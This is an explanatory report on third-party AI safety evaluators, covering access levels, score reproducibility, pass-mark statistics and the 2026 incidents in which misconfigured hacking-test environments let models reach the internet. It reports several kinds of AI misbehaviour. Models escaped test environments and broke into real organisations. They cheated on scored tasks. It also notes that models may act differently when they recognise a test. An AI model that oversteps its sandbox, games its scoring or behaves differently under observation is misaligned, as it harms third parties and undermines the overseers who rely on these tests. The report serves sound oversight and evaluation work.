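# The Reliability of Third-Party AI Safety Evaluators That Serve Many Developers

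## Who are third-party AI safety evaluators, and how does one test reach many developers?

A third-party AI safety evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. Most of this work concerns a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. These companies test their own models before release for dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and for bad behaviour, such as lying. Outside evaluators check, repeat or extend that work.

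There are a few dozen third-party AI safety evaluators worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws recognising such evaluators. Because there are so few, the same ones work with many developers. METR, a non-profit, has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biology, also serves both. Once someone in authority has accepted a safety test, a handful of organisations like these could spread it, along with any mistake in it, to the whole industry.

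### The working vocabulary

An auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. An evaluator can also be an auditor. METR mostly measures what models can do, but when Anthropic wrote a pilot report in 2025 on the risks of its models, METR reviewed it using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

An approved test is a safety test that a regulator, standards body or accreditor has accepted for use, either directly or as part of an evaluator's approved methods. An evaluating organisation is accredited when an authority formally recognises that it is competent and independent enough for a defined kind of work.

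Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs the full test package, which consists of the tasks, computing environment, instructions, scoring rules, pass mark and harness. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test and records what the model does. A language model on its own can only write text, but a harness lets it run a command, read the error message and try again.

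Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model to show its full ability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is an account by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, of its first year. It lists the usual methods, which are rewording the instructions, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, building it better tools and getting round its safeguards. AISI conceded then that it was far from finding the most a determined attacker could get out of a model. Two evaluators using the same test package can report different abilities for the same model because one tried harder to elicit them.

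### Who does the testing in late 2026

Research groups, most of them non-profit, do the best-known work. In August 2026 METR listed its projects as autonomous capabilities, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), developers' monitoring systems, risk assessments and incident investigations. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, covered strategic deception and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Transluce studies behaviour such as manipulation and rogue agents. Redwood Research works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

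Among the companies, Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests hacking ability. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and Vals AI compares models on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance. Among government bodies, AISI tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse and for autonomous action, and it also tests how strong safeguards are. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), focuses on skills relevant to national security, such as cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction. New York launched a state programme in November 2026, though Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly.

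Developers were already sharing evaluators by 2025. When a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) asked who had tested its o3 model, OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. In the autumn of 2026, some of these groups became embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to some internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. The terms differ a good deal, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Anyone who compares an evaluator's findings across companies first has to ask what access each company gave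 it.

### Why developers share evaluators

The most obvious reason the same few teams do this work is that few people have the necessary skills. A test of whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen needs people who know both biology and how to draw abilities out of a language model. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish developing a test from conducting it and interpreting the results. But they note that the three are hard to separate in practice, because someone who did not build a test may struggle to interpret its results, and this also pushes work towards the same teams.

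A shared evaluator can also make comparisons that no developer could make alone. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* identifies the companies as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. None of them would have shared that material with the other three. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote a public one after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

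The third reason is that the tests themselves can be dangerous. A good set of questions about pathogens or break-ins is useful to a criminal. Once public, it may also end up in a model's training data, and a high score might then mean only that the model has seen the answers. A summary of work by several countries' institutes on the AI Security Institute's website gives both as grounds for withholding such datasets. Leaks are less likely when fewer people hold the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against taking this argument too far, since much of the work on biological risk requires no security clearance.

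Relying on a few evaluators has drawbacks. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that government institutes could become a "single point of failure" if their budgets shrink, and AISI itself sees value in many groups working on the same problem in different ways.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are frontier developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessment complements internal safety work but does not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It describes three possible functions for outside assessors: confirming the developer's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning, adding robustness by examining the same safety claim with their own methods, and supplementing the developer's staff with expertise it lacks.

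These functions place conflicting demands on a shared test. Rerunning a test works only if the evaluator reproduces the original closely, but robustness comes from testing in different ways, so repeating a single approved test, even exactly, cannot supply it. Current practice leans towards varied methods. OpenAI, for example, describes its outside lab work as "open-ended testing where outside teams apply their own methods". The Forum's report also leaves developers to choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. It is a guide to voluntary practice that excludes regulatory compliance, so it offers little guidance on how a licensing scheme should work.

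### One test in seven steps

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network without human help. The test that follows is invented, but its format is common. AISI calls such tasks "capture the flag" challenges. The evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, in a computer system, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag.

The institute begins by designing the test, a network of twelve machines with the flag on the best-defended one. The model gets forty attempts and passes if it captures the flag no more than twice. The risk at this stage is measuring the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum asks whether such exercises test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving, and whether a test might be too easy to give warning or too hard to detect a danger already present. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of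 hacking, so a low score on this network may be a poor guide to how the model would do on another.

A regulator or standards body then examines the test and approves it for use. The reviewers may lack the skill to spot a design flaw, or they may approve a written description that differs slightly from what the software does.

The institute then distributes the package to four evaluators, who between them serve every frontier developer. Someone may leak it, but if the institute holds back details for security, each evaluator will fill the gaps with its own guesses, and the four will soon be running different tests under the same name.

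Each evaluator installs the package by building the network on its own servers and connecting the harness to the developer's model. If a technician installs a newer version of one program, the weakness that the model was supposed to exploit may be gone, and then every model passes. If the network isn't fully isolated, the model may attack real computers outside the exercise. If an evaluator reuses one environment for five clients, any error in it affects all five tests.

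When the evaluator runs the test, its elicitation may be weak, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Forum reports that slight changes in wording, or in the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can also alter results. A model can also pass by chance. If it would capture the flag one time in ten over the long run, it still has about a 22% chance of passing by capturing it no more than twice in forty independent attempts.

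After testing, evaluators report their results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for enough detail that others can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. A report can fall short of that standard because the developer redacted details or because the evaluator didn't disclose how little access it had. Readers can also misinterpret a report by taking "passed" to mean "safe". AISI judged the science too young to support certifying systems as safe.

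The last step is replacing the test, and nobody may be responsible for it. A test needs replacing once all models can capture the flag or the solution appears online. Somebody then has to withdraw it, write a successor and get four evaluators to switch on the same day. If only two switch, the developers' results are no longer comparable, and nobody outside might notice.

How many developers a mistake affects depends on when it is made. If a test is written with a flaw that approval doesn't catch, the flaw affects every developer tested. An error in installing the test affects one evaluator's clients, but the field is so small that those clients may be most of the industry. A mistake in a single run affects only one result.

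### What an authority can approve, and what exists so far

When an authority approves a test, it specifies what evaluators run but not who runs it. This makes results easier to compare, but the test becomes outdated over time, and an unskilled evaluator can still run it badly. When the authority approves an evaluator instead, it vouches for the evaluator's staff, independence and procedures and lets it choose its tests. The evaluator can then drop a useless test within a week, but two approved evaluators may measure different things. The authority can also approve an evaluator together with its methods, in which case a large change to the methods might call for a new review.

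No common set of approved tests binds all frontier developers. In 2025, NIST, the American standards agency, proposed drafting a standard on AI testing, but it would be an overarching framework that does not prescribe particular methods. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

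Approval of evaluators has progressed further, at least on paper. California law provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are evaluators that government designates or licenses. The FRONTIER bill in Congress would introduce them at the federal level. Thurnherr and colleagues prefer a light form of accreditation, in which public bodies endorse good evaluators without excluding others from a field that already has few.

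Most frontier testing remains voluntary. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reported at the time that no law required outside evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Several evaluators have adopted their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, but does not specify what a hacking test should contain. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors they pick. That is overstated, because government institutes also test models, but even they need companies' consent to see a model before its release.

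### Five parts of reliability

People who call a safety test reliable may mean any of five things, and a testing scheme can do well on one while failing another. For example, keeping a test fixed for years makes results easy to compare but lets the test become outdated. Testing for longer gives better results, but they may arrive after the release they were meant to inform.

1. The test measures the right thing. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the exact setting of the test.

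2. Different evaluators get the same result from the same model. The Frontier Model Forum admits that assessors design and analyse their studies differently, for want of technical standards, and that this makes results hard to compare.

3. The result comes in time to affect a decision. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, NPR reports, where AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

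4. Every relevant model is covered, including versions that developers use internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents, because it arose much earlier in development.

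5. The report is truthful, and complete enough not to mislead. Transluce controls the text of its report on OpenAI, but the company may request redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI keeps internal. Transluce may, however, tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

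## Does a test give the same result when someone else runs it?

A test is repeatable if an evaluator gets nearly the same score when it reruns the test on the same model with nothing else changed. It is reproducible if a different evaluator, using the same test package, also gets nearly the same score. Language models' outputs are partly random, so no AI test is perfectly repeatable, but an evaluator can measure that randomness by running the test many times. To measure how much scores differ between evaluators, at least two evaluators have to test the same model and compare results.

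### When governments compared scores

Government institutes have checked this on a small scale. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belong, published the scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the American institute got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The scores differed even though all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples first, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight.

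The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. Neither difference had anything to do with maths, and a reader who saw only the first score would have had no reason to doubt it.

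On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes got different scores because they deliberately wrote different instructions, so this time there was no mistake to debug. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute told the model to reason step by step, spent time tuning its instructions to the test, and got 82.7.

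Later joint exercises reveal less about differences between evaluators. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third, which covered AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Three members ran the hacking tests: Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, whose participation the European Commission reports in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They started from a common baseline, then each changed different settings. On fraud and leaks of private data, Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes helped grade the results. This was a sensible way to share the work, but it measures how settings affect a score and gives little evidence of how much two institutes' results would differ. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in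 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST, so that exercise was not a repeat either.

The best direct evidence therefore comes from three institutes testing one model on question sets so easy that the network thought they were probably saturated, meaning that good models all score near the top. Evaluators can differ in many more ways when they run a hacking test with dozens of attempts on several connected machines, so their results probably vary more.

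### What moves the score

A better harness raises the score, sometimes by a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that if the harness keeps track of progress and retries failed actions, a model may finish a long task that it never finishes in a simpler one. Long hacking tasks depend heavily on context, the text a model can take into account at any moment. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness preserved the relevant context as the session grew. A model may wrongly appear harmless because it lost track of passwords it had already found.

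Some changes to a harness matter less. Seah and colleagues removed either the tool that ran Python code or the one that ran typed commands, but left the software on the machine. Success rates fell only slightly, because the models used simple workarounds, such as starting Python with a typed command. These workarounds used more tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. On one set of 79 hacking tasks, called Intercode, removing the Python tool multiplied one model's token use by 13 and the other's by 120. An evaluator with a tight token limit might have cut off many of these attempts and recorded them as failures.

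More elicitation effort usually raises the score, as the American result on SQuAD suggests, but it can also lower it. When the institutes tried two more elaborate sets of instructions in the third exercise, one model's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% to about 62%. A statistical analysis across all the settings found no significant effect from instructions, so the drop may mean little. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had a clearer effect. One model got worse as temperature rose while the other hardly changed, so testing both at the same fixed temperature can put one developer's model at a disadvantage. The report's closing recommendations attribute the decline to the wrong model, which shows that evaluators can also make mistakes when writing up a sound result.

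A higher token limit raises a model's score until the model stops making use of the extra tokens. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest limit. In the third joint exercise, which used weaker models, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. One of those models hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder of two sets of hacking tasks, but it was mostly repeating ideas that had already failed. Hitting the limit therefore doesn't show that the limit was too low. The only way to find out is to run some tasks with more tokens and see whether the score changes.

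More attempts can raise a model's score or leave it unchanged, depending on how the evaluator scores them. Suppose a model solves a task one time in ten. Its average score on that task over many attempts is 10%. If the evaluator gives credit for at least one success in ten independent attempts, the model has a 65% chance of getting credit. The choice matters because a model's results can vary so much between attempts. On Intercode, the two models had mixed results on 49% and 57% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Averaging over more attempts makes a score steadier, although Seah and colleagues saw little improvement after the first five.

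If an evaluator leaves a model's safeguards on while testing its ability, the score usually falls, because the model refuses some tasks and each refusal counts as a failure. In a test of dangerous skills, the low score then looks reassuring even if a user who gets past the safeguards could get much more dangerous help from the model. Evaluators avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse. When the test is of the safeguards, they have to stay on, and the result depends on how hard the evaluator attacks them, since a less determined team would report stronger safeguards. In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, the attackers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that carried one successful trick through whole conversations.

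Many evaluators use a second language model to grade the model being tested. In the third exercise, two grading models and human graders judged whether agents had behaved safely in nine languages. One grading model disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The grading models were mostly more lenient than the humans. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, humans failed it, but a grading model sometimes passed it. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both grading models were stricter than the humans.

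Human graders are an imperfect standard because they also disagreed with one another about cases such as sending a person's data to a doctor without removing the name. The institutes of Singapore and Korea examined data leaks again in a later joint test, and again noted that people and machines may differ over a task and its context (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026).

Evaluators must also decide what to do when a model cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software. METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. OpenAI reports that METR first measured GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that involved cheating. Two honest evaluators with the same transcripts could therefore have reported results that differ by a factor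 of about two. OpenAI wants evaluators to state which successes they disqualified and why, so that readers can see how much a result depends on that judgement.

### How access changes the score

Developers decide how much access an evaluator gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the evaluator can only prompt the model and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. With grey-box access, the evaluator might also see how likely the model was to choose each word, which makes estimates steadier for the same number of runs, or train the model further on the evaluator's own data, which can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. With white-box access, the evaluator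 can examine and alter the model's internal workings.

From these parts Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, written reasoning and the option to switch safety filters off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
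| AL2 | Grey-box, with further training on the evaluator's data and word probabilities | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, with internal activity and full access to safety filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, where release depends on the result |

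Charnock and colleagues relied on public information and expect the levels to need revision. They believe the three levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they concede that the code is open to interpretation. They also think developers could offer AL2 today, but actual access has often been much more limited. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, too little time to meet even the lowest level.

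Unequal access makes developers hard to compare because more access usually raises a model's score. Suppose one developer gives an evaluator a helpful-only model for a month, and another gives the same evaluator the public version for four days. The first model scores 55 on a hacking test and the second scores 40. The second may be less dangerous, or the evaluator may not have had the means to find out. The developer that revealed less also looks safer, so a scheme that publishes scores without access levels rewards secrecy. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that more time and context can also help evaluators discover that an apparent danger was a false alarm.

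Equal access is hard to arrange when people define access differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, counts training data and development documents as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat these as information, separate from access to the model. A developer could therefore say it had granted white-box access and meet only one of the two definitions. Hurel and colleagues call for shared access tiers for this reason, but they also explain why developers limit access, with concerns ranging from theft of the model to stolen passwords. Shared tiers would let readers see when evaluators had different access, though they would not make that access equal.

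### What the spread does to a pass mark

A pass mark turns these differences into right and wrong decisions. If the evaluator's own habits and the randomness of each run are independent of each other, their variances add:

total variance = variance between evaluators + variance within one evaluator

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a score from the average. The variance between runs by the same evaluator reflects repeatability. Reproducibility depends on that variance plus the variance between evaluators, because a second evaluator does a separate run and also has different testing habits.

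In an invented example, a hacking test is scored from 0 to 100, and a model passes if it scores below 50. The model's true score, averaged over many runs by many competent evaluators, is 46, so it should pass. Scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs by the same evaluator and 5 points between evaluators, and both kinds of variation are normally distributed.

Suppose the model's true score is 4 points above the pass mark. With an evaluator whose average matches the true score, that margin is two standard deviations, and the model wrongly fails about 2% of the time. With an evaluator picked at random, the total variance is 2² + 5² = 29, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The margin is then only about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the chance of a wrong fail rises to about 23%. Such errors can also harm the public, because a model with a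 true score of 54, which should fail, would pass about 23% of the time.

The average doesn't show how unfair this is to particular developers. The model with a true score of 46 fails about 69% of the time with an evaluator that reads 5 points high, but almost never with one that reads 5 points low. A developer that knew which evaluator read low, and could choose it, would have little need to improve its model.

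Repeating a test doesn't help much if the same evaluator runs it each time. The average of ten runs by one evaluator picked at random still gives a wrong fail about 21% of the time, because all ten runs share that evaluator's habits. Averaging one run from each of four evaluators lowers the risk to about 7%. A narrow margin of error based on many runs by one evaluator may therefore make a result look more reliable than it is.

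The spread of 5 points between evaluators in the invented example is close to the standard deviation of the three institutes' scores on SQuAD, which was 4.7 points. The British and American institutes reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points for their own results. Three scores are far too few for a firm estimate, and the institutes had deliberately varied their instructions. On GSM8K, where they had meant to do much the same thing, the standard deviation was 3.4 points at first and 0.9 after they aligned their software. If the spread in the invented example were 0.9 points instead of 5, the chance of a wrong fail would be about 3%.

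Statisticians can split the variance of real AI tests in a similar way. NIST does this for 22 models on three question sets in its report AI 800-3, and also estimates how hard each question is. Applying the method to evaluators would require results from several of them on the same model, and the joint exercises have produced very few such results.

### Making a test portable

The GSM8K exercise suggests that evaluators can remove much of the accidental spread if they settle more details in advance. The simplest step is to send every evaluator the same frozen copy of the computing environment, with all its programs and files, so that nobody has to build one from written instructions. Seah and colleagues ran a keyword search on their transcripts for signs of trouble with the environment, such as missing files or unresponsive services, and found them in 13% of one model's failed attempts on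 Intercode and 40% of the other's. The method is crude, and many of those tasks could still be solved another way, but some of the faults clearly lowered the score. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

A frozen copy preserves a mistake like that, and it can't control anything outside itself. Another task required downloading a file from the internet. Both models failed all ten times because the test machine couldn't find the web address, although a person could open the file in an ordinary browser. A portable test has to include such files or at least specify the network connection it needs.

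The package should also come with reference results, the scores that a known model gets when the package runs correctly. An open model works well because nobody can withdraw or quietly update a copy that an evaluator has saved. Before testing a client's model, a new evaluator runs the package on the known model and checks that its score falls within a stated range. If the Singaporean team had started with a reference score of about 96% for Llama on GSM8K, it would have noticed at once that its 89.9% was too low. A supervisor can later run the same check as a proficiency test, using a model whose score the evaluator doesn't know. Reference results also need updating when the software changes. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to a different testing framework, it retested models on the new setup to keep their scores comparable.

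Matching the reference score is necessary but not enough, because a weak known model may never reach the part of the test that is broken. If that model stops after 500,000 tokens, for example, its run won't show that a limit of a million is too low for a stronger model. So the evaluator also needs a trial run with the model it is about to test. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few representative tasks, choosing a token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and checking that every task can be solved. A trial run takes time, which an evaluator with four days may not have. It also lets the evaluator choose settings that produce the result it or its client wants, unless it commits in advance to how it will choose them. The institutes in the 2024 exercise discussed registering their plans beforehand, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

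Evaluators have to disclose their settings. OpenAI wants them to state the claim they were testing, the exact system, the tools, the number of attempts, the budget, how they elicited the model's abilities and how they looked for cheating. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also wants detailed reports but accepts that evaluators differ in what they disclose. Readers can use these details to tell whether a ten-point gap between two scores could come from the models at all, though disclosure doesn't make the scores equal.

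Official guidance on repeating tests so far covers only some types of test. In early 2026 NIST released a draft on automated tests of language models, AI 800-2, for comment. The international network, now called NAAIMES, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which asks evaluators to document every change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. But the guide mainly covers question sets that software can mark. It leaves out tests of agents and attacks on safeguards, which make up much of the work on frontier models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention next.

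### Fixed settings or best effort

Many evaluators would object that this standardisation defeats the purpose of a safety test. Criminals won't use the approved harness or stop at the approved number of tokens, so evaluators who have to do both may report that a model can't do something that a patient attacker could soon make it do. The evidence supports this objection. AISI's scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, and a harness that didn't preserve context would have understated what GPT-5.5 could do.

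NAAIMES addresses the objection by separating how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator marks them. Marking should always be the same, but how strictly to fix the prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators keep them constant to see how models respond to identical conditions, and adapt them to each model to find out what it can do at its best. OpenAI makes a similar distinction and asks evaluators to say which kind of claim their setup supports.

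An evaluator can report both a fixed run and a best-effort run. The fixed run shows whether two evaluators, or two models, really differ. The best-effort run gives a better idea of the danger, and the gap between the two shows how much the result depends on elicitation. The institutes in the 2024 exercise did something similar on SQuAD when they published the scores from all three approaches, and they found that the range gave a fuller picture of the model.

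Someone still has to choose the fixed harness, and that choice can favor some developers' models. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, and suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. That would be convenient, but a harness made by one competitor may well suit that company's models best. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring several fixed harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, but this would require more testing.

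It would also have to specify which run the pass mark applies to. If it applies to the fixed run, evaluators will agree more often, but they may all pass a model that is dangerous when a skilled person uses it. If it applies to the best-effort run, the result again depends partly on who did the testing, and a less skilled evaluator is more likely to pass a dangerous model. For tests of dangerous abilities, the safer rule is to fail a model that crosses the mark on either run, and to use the fixed run to check the evaluators.

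## What happens when an evaluator shared by many developers makes a mistake?

When two evaluators get different scores for the same model, readers can at least see that something may be wrong. They get no such warning from a fault in an environment that one evaluator uses for all its clients, because the fault affects every client's tests in the same way. Irregular, the company that tests hacking ability, had such a fault in 2026, when it ran tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in environments that should have been closed but were open to the internet. Models from all four developers got into the systems of real organisations.

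### How the fault came to light

Irregular is a small company. It had about 35 employees in August, according to a PitchBook figure in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Omer Nevo, who founded it with Dan Lahav in 2023, said it had 50 in an interview for Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). Irregular's August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, says the company runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

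Developers turn off some of a model's safeguards for these tests, so if the environment isn't sealed, there is little else to keep the model from reaching real targets. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models were also falsely told they had no internet access.

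On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Irregular was not involved, but the disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, spread over six runs.

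In the incident that did the most damage, a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one. Over four runs, the model attacked the real company and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, a model put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last incident, a model broke into a company unconnected to the exercise, then concluded that its target was real and stopped.

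On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular then told its other clients, but the public heard about the fault one developer at a time.

| Developer | When its models broke in | How it found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and again from April | Its own reviews in July and August | 30 July (three incidents) and September (a fourth) |
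| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

*Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Meta's model got information from a website and changed its database. Google's model got into three companies' systems, and Globes reports that it stopped once it identified a website as real. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that people had spent those weeks reading about separate breakouts at different companies, when much of the problem lay with one supplier.

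Anthropic's fourth incident shows how hard it is to establish the size of a fault afterwards. The AI agents that searched transcripts for the July review missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and learned from them that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its hacking tests, and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan and review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's final count was seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner.

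### One issue or many incidents?

Irregular has maintained that there was only one problem. When Meta disclosed its incident, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey). Two days later, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that a spokesperson, asked whether the fault had affected any other clients, had declined to give details because the investigation was still going on. Irregular later said it had told Google more than a week earlier.

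In its August account, Irregular again described the disclosures as one underlying issue and "not materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to a single scenario, in which its engineers had picked a fictional company name without noticing that a real website used it. Models went outside the simulation in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were in total. It also wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google didn't comment until September.

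Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also objected that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name: its staff had overlooked the website, the website was little known, and new websites appear all the time. The difference matters because Irregular proposes to keep rechecking its fictional names, which would help only if the real website appeared after the company designed the test. Woodward said that without dates or a way to verify the repairs, an outsider couldn't show that anything in the account was false.

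Irregular is right that the open connection links the cases, so they were not four independent failures of four developers' models. But its claim of a single scenario doesn't fit Anthropic's report, in which each of the first three incidents came from a different fictional scenario and the matching name explains only one of them.

The missing total also matters because only Irregular can easily supply it. Irregular ran the tests and is the only party that could compare all the logs. It wrote that models from several clients had targeted the same website, so adding up the developers' disclosures could count one victim twice. The sum could also miss a victim if a client hasn't disclosed anything.

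Lahav, the chief executive, gave a shorter explanation in November, reported in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He blamed human error and time pressures, said staff hadn't set up the isolation controls as intended, and called the repair "very straightforward". He said Irregular had solved the problem on the day "everything happened". The incidents ran from January to July, so he presumably meant the day the company learned of them. Irregular had promised a white paper on safer testing in August, but the paper still had no publication date in November.

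### What the developers did not check

The fault was in Irregular's environment, but its clients could have found it. Anthropic acknowledged that neither company had carefully tested every possible route to the internet before starting, watched the logs in real time, or read the transcripts and network records thoroughly enough. The prompt didn't tell the model which systems it was allowed to attack. The seven runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a person or program watching live would probably have had time to step in.

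A month later, Anthropic went further in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), conceding that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring tightening its own security, including by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

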